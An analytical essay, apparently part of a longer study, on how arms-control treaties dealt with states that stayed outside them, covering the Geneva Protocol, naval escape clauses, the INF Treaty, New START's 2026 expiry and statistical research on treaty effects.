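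France, for example, could not start a gas war against another party, but if that party or one of its allies used gas, France could respond in kind. Once enough states had made reservations like this, the protocol worked among its parties as a ban on first use. Joining was therefore fairly safe, since a party attacked with gas always had the right to reply with it. But the threat to reply was credible only if a state kept a stock of gas, so the protocol gave its members no reason to disarm.

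Fear of retaliation seems to have restrained governments more than the legal duty did. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both were parties to the Geneva Protocol. Ethiopia had no gas to use in return. Japan used gas in China, which could do little to retaliate. The main powers in Europe held large stocks of gas during the Second World War but did not use them against each other's armies.

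Japan and the United States both signed the protocol in 1925, but Japan ratified it only in 1970 and the United States in 1975. In the United States, the army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans' groups and the chemical industry campaigned against it, and the Senate sent it back to committee in 1926 without a vote. President Nixon submitted it again in 1970, after renouncing germ weapons. By then the United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and senators rejected his view that the protocol allowed both. President Ford ended the dispute by giving up most first use of them in war. The United States then ratified with a reservation that let it respond to a gas attack with gas but not with germ weapons.

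Japan's delay is harder to explain. Its army had an obvious reason to oppose ratification while it was using gas in China, but the government did not ratify until 25 years after that army ceased to exist in 1945.

Many states have since withdrawn their reservations, particularly after the 1972 ban on biological weapons and the 1993 ban on chemical weapons. The 1993 ban forbids states to possess gas, so they cannot keep a right to retaliate with it. SIPRI notes that former French and British colonies that took over the protocol at independence inherited the French or British reservations, whereas those that acceded separately did not.

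The failure of another treaty, signed on the same day as the Geneva Protocol, shows why reservations of this kind can be useful. That treaty would have set up international supervision of the arms trade and needed 14 ratifications to enter into force. Sixteen states ratified it, but many did so on condition that others ratified too, and it never took effect. The reservations to the Geneva Protocol addressed a similar worry by allowing a state to join at once and be released only if the danger arose.

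### The escape clause of 1930

Naval treaties limited warships without banning them, so they could release their parties gradually. At Washington in 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to build no battleship above 35,000 tons and to fit no gun with a calibre (inner barrel diameter) above 16 inches. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. These limits formed Part III of the London treaty. France and Italy signed the rest of the treaty but did not accept Part III, because they could not settle their own naval rivalry.

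That rivalry threatened Britain in the Mediterranean. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) recalled that the other three had therefore added an escape clause "as an afterthought". This clause, Article 21 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, let a party raise its own limit if it believed that new building by a state outside Part III had materially affected its security. The party first had to tell the other two how large an increase it needed and why. They could then make a "proportionate increase" in the same category of ship. Nobody had to approve the first increase or check the reasons for it.

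Britain used the clause in July 1936. Its limit for destroyers, which hunt submarines, was 150,000 tons, and states outside Part III had begun or planned more than 70 submarines in Europe. Britain announced that it would keep another 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States, which had the same limit, said "very reluctantly" that it would do likewise. Japan's limit was 105,500 tons, so its proportionate increase was

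105,500 × 40,000 ÷ 150,000 ≈ 28,100 tons

Japan decided to keep 11,059 extra tons of destroyers and 15,598 of submarines, according to the press report *Old Naval Vessels*. The total was below 28,100 tons, but the treaty allowed an increase only in destroyers, the category Britain had named. A British precaution against European submarines had thus led Japan to keep more submarines in the Pacific. The American ambassador reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* that a British official said Japan's figures were unclear but the submarines were not very alarming.

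The New Zealand Herald doubted that the American and Japanese increases had much to do with Britain's problem. It attributed them to Japan's plans in Asia and its antagonism with the United States.

That December, Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that Britain would use Article 21 again, to keep five old cruisers. According to the official record of the debate, Hansard (1936), he cited "the deterioration of the general international situation" but named no new ships built by an outsider, although the article applied only in response to such ships. The United States had already said that it would not object. Keeping the cruisers did little harm because the limits were due to expire at the end of the month, but it showed how easily a party could stretch a condition when it alone judged whether the condition was met.

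### Japan and the 14-inch gun

Japan wanted a "common upper limit", which would have entitled it to a fleet as large as the American or British one. It left the next London conference in January 1936 when the others refused. The United States, Britain and France then settled for a treaty that limited the size and guns of each ship. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, Davis (1936) regretted that the treaty did not reduce total tonnage and that neither Japan nor Italy had signed it.

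Article 4 of the 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* lowered the maximum gun calibre for battleships from 16 inches to 14. If even one of the five Washington powers had not agreed to the lower figure by 1 April 1937 at the latest, the maximum would be 16 inches. No party had to invoke this rule or give a reason.

In January 1937 Britain prepared a formal appeal to Japan. *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, by the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, summarises it. All the other major naval powers had accepted a 14-inch limit on guns, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and Japan had to decide whether to be the only opponent. According to Hull (1937), in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*, Japan replied that it opposed limits on the type of ship without limits on the number. This was a reasonable position for a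 country that expected its rivals to build more ships than it could, because larger guns were one way to make up the difference.

Japan formally refused on 27 March. When the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament about the refusal, one member suggested that the treaty was now worth "practically nil", and Eden disagreed (Hansard (1937)). The parties still had to announce their building plans and wait four months before starting a ship, but Britain got no such information from Japan.

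The automatic rule was hardest on Britain, which had most wanted smaller guns. Britain had pressed for the 14-inch limit largely to save money, according to the naval history site Navy General Board, and armed its first two new battleships with 14-inch guns. The United States had not yet chosen guns for its own two. In June 1937 it asked the Washington powers once more whether they would keep to 14 inches, according to the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*. It then chose 16-inch guns.

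### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

The limit on battleship size did not change automatically. Under Article 25 of the 1936 treaty, if a non-party authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, any party could exceed them as far as it thought its security required. That party first had to tell the others what it planned and why, and all the parties had to try to keep the increases small. Three months after the first notice, every party was free to depart from the limits unless the parties had agreed otherwise.

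In February 1938 Eden spoke of "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building or planning ships beyond the limits (Hansard (1938)). Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for information and assurances, which it refused to give on 12 February. According to the press report *Details Refused*, Japan argued that its silence did not prove it was building such ships, and offered to discuss limits on numbers.

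Japan's first point troubled the Americans too. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship and that using Article 25 was "open to serious objection". He relied instead on Japan's refusal to answer, which he said affected American security. On a strict reading, the article required an actual ship, or at least a decision to build one.

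The United States gave notice around 1 April and wanted no upper limit. France said it would not use the clause unless another European power went above 35,000 tons, according to the press report *Naval Force*. On 30 June the three governments signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun calibre at 16 inches. Duff Cooper, by then the British navy minister, told Parliament that this was higher than Britain wanted but the lowest figure they could agree on (Hansard (1938)). Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European powers would do the same. Germany accepted the new limit in a separate protocol, also on 30 June. The Soviet Union accepted it in July, and Italy joined the main protocol in December.

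A press report from Tokyo, *Navy Strength*, suggested that Japan would have to build larger ships if others now went above 35,000 tons. Japan had already laid down the battleship Yamato in November 1937. She displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, both well beyond even the new limits. The suspicion was correct, but the parties had negotiated without knowing the ship's size.

### Did the escape clauses help?

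The escape clauses probably made agreement possible. Britain probably would not have accepted a fixed number of destroyers in 1930 while France and Italy could build any number of submarines. Without the clauses, a party that felt threatened could only have broken the treaty or left it. In 1938 the parties had to consult first, and they agreed on a higher limit, although the United States would have preferred no limit.

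The drawback was that one outsider could change the terms for everyone. Japan ended the 14-inch gun limit simply by refusing to accept it, and the next year its secrecy about shipbuilding led to a higher tonnage limit. The American response to Japan also allowed Germany to build a 45,000-ton battleship, though France had no need of one itself.

The parties could not have avoided this by lifting the limit only for ships meant to counter Japan, because a battleship built to fight Japan could also sail to the Atlantic. Any increase therefore concerned every other navy.

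In principle, an escape clause can also deter an outsider, which can expect its rivals to respond to anything it builds. The clause in the 1936 treaty did not deter Japan, even though the United States could build far more ships. Japan had begun designing the Yamato in 1934 and hoped that a few very powerful ships would offset American numbers. The treaty also barred the parties' shipyards from building oversized ships for outsiders, but Japan had its own yards.

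The clauses also had different triggers, which affected how the parties could use them. The gun rule depended on a public fact and a fixed date, so there was nothing to dispute, but the parties could not weigh whether Japan's refusal justified larger guns. Article 25 let them adjust their response, but it required evidence about secret building that they did not have. The 1930 clause required only a party's own opinion, and Britain twice used it to keep old ships. The negotiators of 1936 seem to have had doubts about the treaty's provisions, since Article 29 declares that none of them is a precedent for any future treaty.

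## The INF Treaty and New START as two-party limits beside a growing third power

The naval treaties of 1930 and 1936 let their parties build more ships if an outsider did. Two later treaties between Washington and Moscow had no such clause, although neither included China, which then built up its forces. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missile and ended in 2019. New START, signed in 2010, capped long-range nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026.

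### Why two parties were enough in 1987

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and inspections continued until 2001.

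The INF Treaty needed only two parties because it dealt with a dispute between two alliances in Europe. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile that could hit most NATO countries but not the United States. European governments feared that the United States would not risk its own cities by retaliating for an attack on theirs. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in five European countries while offering talks on limiting both sides' weapons.

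Moscow at first wanted the INF Treaty to count British and French missiles, but Mikhail Gorbachev dropped that demand. West Germany separately promised to scrap its 72 older missiles, which would have carried American warheads. In 1986 Gorbachev proposed keeping 33 SS-20s in Asia, where they could have reached China, but the next year he accepted a worldwide ban without any concession from China.

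### China's missiles and the 2007 proposal

In 1988 China had few missiles in the range banned by the INF Treaty. Shephard Media's *US withdrawal from INF upsets China* reports that Moscow began to complain in the 1990s, when China deployed two types of short-range missile, mostly aimed at Taiwan. In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate that 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles fell within the banned range. When he was asked how many he had, he answered, "I have none, sir," according to Fox News' *Adm. Harris*. A commission set up by Congress put the share at about 95 per cent of more than 2,000 missiles, as quoted in The National Interest's *China's Missiles Are a Dumb Reason for America to Quit*.

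These estimates show how much China relied on the banned class of missiles, but they overstate the American disadvantage. The United States had cruise missiles of similar range on its ships and submarines, where the treaty allowed them.

Russia had no ocean between itself and its neighbours' missiles. In 2007 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the INF Treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Crook notes in *United States and Russia reaffirm support for INF treaty* that President Putin and other officials were also suggesting in public that the treaty no longer suited Russia's security.

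That October the two governments tried to bring other countries into the ban. In the *Joint United States-Russian Statement* (2007), circulated at the United Nations, they complained that the treaty limited "only a few States" while more countries acquired such missiles. They called on all interested countries to discuss giving up this class of missiles and destroying any they had. No other country took up the proposal.

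The proposal failed largely because of its terms. The United States and Russia had already destroyed the missiles it covered, so they would have given up nothing new, while China would have had to scrap nearly all of its land-based missile force. Both would also have kept their missiles at sea and in the air, where they were much stronger than China. The statement offered no money, security promise or cuts in other weapons to compensate. India and Pakistan had a further reason to refuse, since each would have needed the other to join, and India would have needed China to join too.

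### The missile that ended the treaty

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that violated the INF Treaty. It later identified the missile by its Russian name, 9M729. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had probably begun developing it in secret by the mid-2000s. If so, Russia may already have been working on a banned missile when it invited other countries to join the ban.

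Coats explained how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed a party to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a missile that could travel a banned distance from a mobile launcher on land.

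Russia denied any violation. It acknowledged the missile only after Washington named it, and said the longest test had covered less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers and journalists. American and NATO officials stayed away, arguing that observers could not determine the missile's range from a stationary canister. The United States demanded that Russia destroy the missiles and their launchers, and Russia refused.

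Russia in turn accused the United States of breaking the treaty by using medium-range rockets as targets in missile-defence tests, arming drones, and installing Mk-41 launchers at a missile-defence site in Romania. The accusation about target rockets was weak because the treaty covered only missiles designed or tested to deliver weapons. The one about launchers was stronger because American ships use the Mk-41 to fire cruise missiles. Washington said the version in Romania could not do so. But sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a Mk-41 on land in California. The test made Russia's concern look more reasonable, although the Pentagon said that launcher differed from the one in Romania.

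When Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, he cited Russia's violation of it and China's absence from it. Harris had already told senators that a two-party ban did not fit "a multi-polar world", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *PACOM Boss Says INF Treaty is Outdated*. Gregory Kulacki, an American specialist on China's nuclear forces, called such arguments "dubious". He pointed out in The National Interest that the American nuclear arsenal was more than ten times the size of China's. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave formal notice.

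The Russian missile was probably the decisive cause of the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty. Over five years, two American administrations accused Russia of breaching the treaty, and the formal case for leaving rested on that breach. As late as December 2017, the Trump administration supported the treaty and wanted Russia to return to compliance. Most of the evidence remains secret, but Russia's delay in admitting that the missile existed makes its account less credible.

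China's missiles probably made both governments less willing to save the treaty. The day after it ended, the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to place new missiles in Asia. Ivanov's remark shows that missiles in neighbouring countries were part of Russia's motive, but China's build-up cannot explain Russia's violation by itself. The Congressional Research Service also lists Russia's fear of NATO's missile defences and precision weapons, and in 2017 a senior American general told Congress that Russia had deployed the new missile to threaten NATO.

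### New START runs out

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments extended it for five years in 2021, the only extension the text permitted. By then inspections had stopped because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, objecting to American inspections of its nuclear sites while NATO was helping Ukraine.

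Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's limits for another year if Washington did the same and avoided steps that would upset the balance, such as building up missile defences. Trump called the idea "good" but never accepted it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding cap for the first time in more than fifty years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

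The main American argument was about China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said an agreement that ignored China's build-up "will undoubtedly leave the United States and our allies less safe". Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, told the Conference on Disarmament that a treaty with only one nuclear power was unsuited to 2026. He expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to Mondo's *SAD poziva na novi nuklearni sporazum*.

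China's ambassador, Shen Jian, refused to join the talks. China has an estimated 600 warheads, compared with about 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) records that China gave a similar answer to the first Trump administration. Its smaller arsenal is a fair argument, but a better one for refusing cuts than for refusing a cap above its present number. A cap would also require China to let others check its numbers, and a country with a small arsenal may fear that inspectors would reveal where to strike it.

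Russia said it would in principle join wider talks if Britain and France did too. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, repeated in October that their arsenals could not be ignored, according to Novosti's *Rusija i SAD ne mogu da ignorišu nuklearni arsenal Britanije i Francuske*. In December Alexei Meshkov, a senior Russian senator, told the news agency TASS that any reductions should take account of the West's combined forces. He also claimed, in remarks carried by the Russian broadcaster Vesti, that the British and French arsenals had grown while Russia and the United States cut theirs. This claim is misleading, because the British and French arsenals are both smaller than at the end of the Cold War, though Britain raised its ceiling in 2021.

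Britain and France together have roughly 500 warheads, compared with China's 600. If the United States considers China's arsenal too large to leave out of a treaty, Russia can reasonably say the same about the arsenals of America's treaty allies. The American case is stronger in one respect, because China's arsenal has grown much faster. But Britain and France can argue, as China does, that their forces are too small to limit before the largest powers make deep cuts.

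### Talks without negotiations

American officials met Russian and then Chinese representatives in Geneva on 23 and 24 February 2026 to discuss a wider treaty, and also spoke to Britain and France, according to a Reuters report carried by the Bulgarian news site Fakti. No negotiations followed. The declaration from the Shenzhen summit in November, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention limits on arsenals.

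Two details from the summit hint at some movement in China's position. Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons if China stopped building, which he called "a hard thing" to do. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi also left out China's usual demand that the two larger powers make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But Trump is the only source for the offer, and an omission from one speech is weak evidence of a new policy. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told Interfax that he understood China's position to be unchanged and saw no grounds to expect formal two-party or three-party talks soon.

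### How much growth a two-party limit can bear

A simple model shows why a third state's growth puts pressure on a two-party limit. Suppose each party may have L warheads and the third state has T. Each party compares its own force with the other two combined, in case it has to face both. If it insists on matching them, it needs L to be at least L + T, which is impossible unless T is zero. Suppose instead that it will settle for 70 per cent of their combined total, an invented figure. It then accepts the limit as long as

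L ≥ 0.7 × (L + T), or T ≤ 3L ÷ 7

Under New START's limit of 1,550 warheads, a third state can have up to about 660 before a party to the treaty would want a higher limit. The Los Angeles Times puts China's arsenal at 200 in 2020, well below that threshold. An arsenal of 600 would be just under it, and one of 1,000 would exceed it. A two-party limit therefore lasts only while the third state's arsenal stays well below the limit.

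The comparison makes China look stronger than it is, because New START's limit of 1,550 covered only deployed warheads, while the estimate of 600 Chinese warheads includes those in storage. The choice of test matters more than the exact number of Chinese warheads, and many experts would reject the 70 per cent test. They argue that a country can deter two enemies at once if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to destroy what either enemy values most, regardless of how many warheads the two have combined. Supporters of a larger force reply that the United States also aims at its enemies' missiles, so more Chinese missiles mean more targets.

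The INF Treaty set the limit at zero, so any third state that had the banned missiles exceeded it from the start. The ban still lasted 31 years, partly because the parties could use missiles on ships and aircraft for many of the same purposes.

### A higher ceiling, a ratio or a review

The United States and Russia could raise their limit without China's agreement. In the model, a Chinese arsenal of 1,000 warheads would require a limit of about 2,330 for each party, which they could reach fairly quickly by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles. But because the limit has to be the same for both, each new Chinese warhead would allow them between four and five more in total. Much of the American increase would only offset the Russian one, and China would have a new reason to build more warheads.

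A ratio would bring China into the treaty and limit all three countries, with China at a lower level. The American, Russian and Chinese warhead stockpiles are currently estimated to be in a ratio of about 20 to 20 to 3. If the United States cut 2,000 warheads while China stopped at 600, the American lead over China would fall from nearly seven to one to little more than three to one. But China would have to accept a lower rank in writing, as Japan did in the 1922 naval treaty and later refused to do. Russia would also want British and French warheads counted on the American side of the ratio.

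A freeze would hold arsenals at a similar ratio without requiring governments to agree that the ratio was fair. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes a freeze for all five recognised nuclear powers, alongside new talks between the United States and Russia. It would constrain China most, because China's arsenal is now expanding fastest.

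The third remedy is a review that starts when the outsider's arsenal passes a stated size, such as 1,000 warheads. The parties would have to meet and decide whether to change their limits, which would stay in force for a fixed period while they talked. This is stricter than the naval escape clause of 1930, which let a party raise its limit on its own judgement. It would be hard to know when China had passed the threshold, since it does not publish the size of its arsenal. The parties could agree in advance to use an outside estimate, but either could still dispute it, or leave the treaty if the review failed.

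A review is probably the most practical choice for a new treaty between the United States and Russia. It would keep the limits, and ideally restore inspections, without waiting for China or allowing more weapons in advance. Russia would presumably want its own threshold for the British and French arsenals. If that threshold were also 1,000, their combined total would have to double before Russia could call a review.

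## What the cases share and where they differ

Of thirteen treaties concluded between 1907 and 2017, only the Montreal Protocol eventually included every state. Some, such as the INF Treaty, were never intended to include all states.

| Treaty | Who stayed out | Exemptions granted or refused | Treatment of outsiders | Late joiners and why | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague rules on land war, 1907 | Several states that fought in the Second World War | All parties released if an outsider joined the war | No duties towards them | – | Custom by 1939 |
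| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Japan and the United States, for decades | Reservations allowing retaliation | Many parties kept the right to use gas on them | Japan (1970), reason unclear; United States (1975), after giving up most first use of tear gas and herbicides | In effect, a ban on first use |
| London naval treaty, 1930 | France and Italy, from the tonnage limits | Escape clause | Parties could match their building | None | Britain used the clause twice; limits expired in 1936 |
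| London naval treaty, 1936 | Japan | Escape clause | Parties could exceed the limits; no oversized ships built for outsiders | Italy (1938), reason unclear | Limits rose twice |
| NPT, 1968 | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan; North Korea's exit disputed | Five arsenals permitted | Limits on nuclear sales, waived for India | South Africa, China, France, Ukraine, Argentina, Brazil; mixed causes | Nine nuclear-armed states |
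| INF Treaty, 1987 | China and other missile owners | Missiles at sea and in the air left out | Invited in 2007 to give up their missiles | None | Ended in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Nobody since 2009 | Extra time for developing countries; reviewed uses | Trade ban, unless they complied | South Korea (trade); India and China (money) | Universal |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan | Peaceful uses and police tear gas; extra time | Limits on chemical trade | Libya (wider deal); Syria (threat of attack) | Russian and American declared stocks destroyed |
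| Test ban, 1996 | Nine of the 44 states it needs | China's civilian explosions put off to a future review | None | Colombia (2008) and Indonesia (2012), neither nuclear-armed | Not in force |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | Korea exemption and nine-year deferral refused | No trade penalty | Lebanon (2026), reason unclear | 55 million mines destroyed; five withdrawals |
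| Cluster munitions ban, 2008 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel | Some advanced weapons; joint operations with outsiders | Parties must urge them to join | No major possessor | 1.49 million munitions destroyed; one withdrawal |
| New START, 2010 | China, Britain, France and others | None | None | None | Expired in 2026 |
| Nuclear ban, 2017 | All nine nuclear-armed states | Up to ten years to disarm after joining, extendable by five | No trade penalty | No nuclear-armed state | No warheads destroyed |

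### Does one outsider's possession defeat the treaty's purpose?

The bans on landmines and cluster munitions could do some good without the main possessors, because a mine that Norway does not lay cannot injure anyone, whatever the United States keeps in its warehouses. The landmine ban's supporters could therefore refuse the Korea exemption without making the ban useless. Limits on fleets were different because each navy decided what it needed based on its rivals' fleets, so Japan's secrecy about its battleships was enough to raise the limit for everyone.

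Negotiators who expect an outsider to cause this kind of trouble can allow the parties to respond if it does, as in the naval treaties, or keep the treaty from taking effect until the outsider joins, as in the test ban. The naval limits weakened under pressure but applied for some years, while the test ban has still not taken effect after thirty years.

Chemical weapons fall between mines and battleships in how much a party's security suffers when other states stay out of the treaty. An army without gas can answer a gas attack with other weapons, so most parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention lost little security when Egypt and North Korea stayed out. Israel, which has hostile neighbours and doubts their promises, considers the risk greater.

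How much a non-signatory matters can also change during a treaty's life. China's missiles hardly mattered to the INF Treaty in 1987, but thirty years later both parties cited them as a reason to doubt it.

The 2017 nuclear ban is hard to explain in these terms. A single nuclear-armed state outside the treaty can defeat the aim of eliminating nuclear weapons, yet the negotiators let the treaty take effect once any fifty states had joined. That makes sense only if the treaty's first task is to stigmatise the weapon, and Bower's findings on landmines give modest support to the hope that this can work. The recent withdrawals from the landmine ban are also hard to explain in these terms. Finland and Poland left because they feared the Russian army, and they would have feared it almost as much if Russia had no mines.

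### Can the parties withhold something the outsider needs?

The Montreal Protocol's parties controlled the markets that South Korean exporters depended on, and in the participation model each new party made staying out more expensive. The Chemical Weapons Convention's parties could withhold only certain chemicals, which mattered to American companies but not enough to make Egypt or Israel join. Nuclear suppliers left India short of uranium for decades, but India valued its weapons more than the fuel, and the suppliers eventually relaxed their restrictions even though India kept its weapons.

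Parties can also offer such goods as a reward. Wasil and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency and the chemical weapons organisation help their members with peaceful uses of the technology. This reward attracts fewer states if outsiders can get it too, which is why the India waiver annoyed states that had accepted full inspection.

The landmine and cluster munitions bans offered the United States nothing comparable. It made its own weapons, and many of the richer parties were its allies, so they were unlikely to threaten its other trade.

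North Korea and Taiwan are awkward cases for opposite reasons. North Korea has kept its weapons despite heavy UN sanctions, while the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade limits penalise Taiwan even though it wants to join the treaty.

### If one state is exempted, can others claim the same ground?

An exemption for Korea would have been hard to confine to Korea, because many countries have a dangerous border and several governments at the landmine talks were already asking for exceptions of their own. The NPT's exemption was easier to contain because no other state could qualify after the 1967 cut-off, but it was still unpopular. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", though it later joined.

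The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 waiver exempted India by name without setting criteria for exemptions, so Pakistan asked for the same terms and China kept selling Pakistan reactors.

An exemption can also be safe if every party may use it and little harm follows. Police in any country may use tear gas under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Every party to the Montreal Protocol could request critical-use exemptions, and the requests dwindled. The naval escape clause was also open to every party, but the results were worse because a British increase in destroyers entitled Japan to an increase too.

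These answers explain much of the difference in outcomes. The Montreal Protocol could work despite a few small outsiders and exemptions that any qualifying state might use, and its members could withhold a market from states that stayed out. The test ban's negotiators thought the treaty could not start without certain states, but they had nothing to offer or withhold that would bring those states in. The landmine ban also had no leverage over the United States, but it could work without US participation. Because the questions were drawn from these thirteen treaties, the fact that they fit most of them is not much of a test. The Montreal Protocol also had cheap substitutes for the chemicals it banned, which would have helped it whatever the answers were.

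### How common are escape and exit clauses?

Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, finds that in a much larger sample of international agreements, 19 per cent have an escape clause and 70 per cent let a party withdraw. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, have no escape clause, withdrawal provision or time limit.

*(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book, explains the design. Koremenos drew 234 agreements at random from the UN's treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders judged what problem each agreement was meant to solve, and a separate group recorded its provisions. This reduced the risk that a coder would infer the problem from the provisions.

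Koremenos argues that states choose these clauses to suit the problem, and that their detailed terms prevent abuse. These terms set whether a party needs approval to use an escape clause, whether it must prove that circumstances have changed, and how much notice it must give before leaving. The 1930 naval clause required neither approval nor proof, which made it easy to use beyond its intended purpose.

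A time limit can also persuade cautious states to join. *(Re)discovering the continent* describes long bargaining over the NPT's duration, in which the United States and the Soviet Union eventually compromised with the states that were renouncing nuclear weapons. The initial 25-year term gave those states a chance to reconsider if the treaty turned out badly.

Helfer explains in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that an easy exit encourages more states to join and lets them accept stricter rules, but also makes members less willing to invest in a treaty that their partners may leave. He cites an earlier count by Koremenos and Nau, in which 60 per cent of 142 treaties had exit clauses but more than half of the security agreements did not. By contrast, all the weapons treaties in the table from 1968 onwards have one. Most of the agreements in that count had only two parties, though,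 and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more common in treaties with more parties.

States have seldom used these withdrawal clauses. According to SIPRI, North Korea was the first state to invoke one in a modern multilateral arms-control treaty when it left the NPT in 2003. An unused clause may still have mattered to a government that would not have joined without it.

Exemptions that give some members different obligations seem to be rare. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), an early report on the project of the same name, covers 25 security agreements. More than a quarter gave members unequal procedural rights, for example in voting or monitoring, but only one (4 per cent) set unequal goals. The sample is small, but it suggests that states do not usually accept terms like those of the NPT, which permits only some members to have nuclear arsenals.

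The data cannot show how many holdouts would have joined if a treaty had included an escape clause. The sample contains only agreements that states ratified and brought into force, so it excludes failures like the test ban.

### Do treaties restrain their members or attract the willing?

Members of a weapons treaty usually behave better than outsiders, but perhaps they would have done so without the treaty. Suppose that 20 of 100 states want a weapon, the other 80 do not, and the treaty changes no state's behaviour. If all 80 join, along with five of the 20, then 5 of the 85 members (about 6 per cent) seek the weapon, compared with all 15 outsiders. The treaty would look very effective, although the difference comes entirely from which states joined.

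This is the selection-effect objection, and it is a serious problem for research on the NPT. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reviews 13 statistical studies. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant link. Secrecy also weakens the studies, because nobody knows exactly when some weapons programmes began. And so few states have built a bomb that reclassifying a few cases can change the result.

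Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce the selection problem in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* As CSIS explains, they first estimated how likely each state was to ratify the NPT in a given year, then paired similar cases inside and outside the treaty and compared what the states did. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member. These are simulated figures for a state that faces threats and has the means to build a bomb, not for an average country.

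If each figure is taken as a constant yearly chance of starting a programme, the difference over ten years is large:

1 − (1 − 0.0665)¹⁰ ≈ 50 per cent outside the treaty

1 − (1 − 0.0114)¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent inside it

Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide its aim, so two states that look alike may have very different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how large such a hidden difference would have to be to reverse their finding, and CSIS reports that it would have to be quite large. Their study is probably the best statistical evidence that the NPT restrains its members, but it does not settle the question.

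CSIS also points out that a treaty may restrain a later government even if the one that joined had no interest in the weapon. New leaders who want a bomb must either cheat under inspection or withdraw and reveal their plans. The landmine ban may be an example. Poland and Finland announced large mine purchases only after deciding to leave, which suggests that membership had held them back for a time.

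A treaty that only willing states join can still be useful. A government that accepts inspections gives its neighbours information they could not get from a promise alone, and they may then feel less need for weapons of their own.

### What preceded late accession

States that joined a treaty late offer the best evidence of its influence, because they had first refused to join. But several other things had usually changed by the time they joined.

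South Africa lost its security need for nuclear weapons as a change of government approached, and it is unclear from the evidence which mattered more. The country disarmed before it joined the NPT, so membership did not cause the disarmament.

Argentina and Brazil both joined the NPT years after their military governments ended, so civilian rule was not enough to bring them in quickly. The exemption may have been necessary for China and France to join, but it had not changed since 1968, so it cannot explain why they joined when they did.

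Payment is easier to identify as a reason for joining where a government said what payment it wanted, as India and China did before joining the Montreal Protocol, though the trade ban may also have contributed. For South Korea, the threat to its exports is the better explanation. Ukraine held out for better terms, so the package it received clearly mattered, but nobody can say how much the fuel, the money and the security assurances each contributed.

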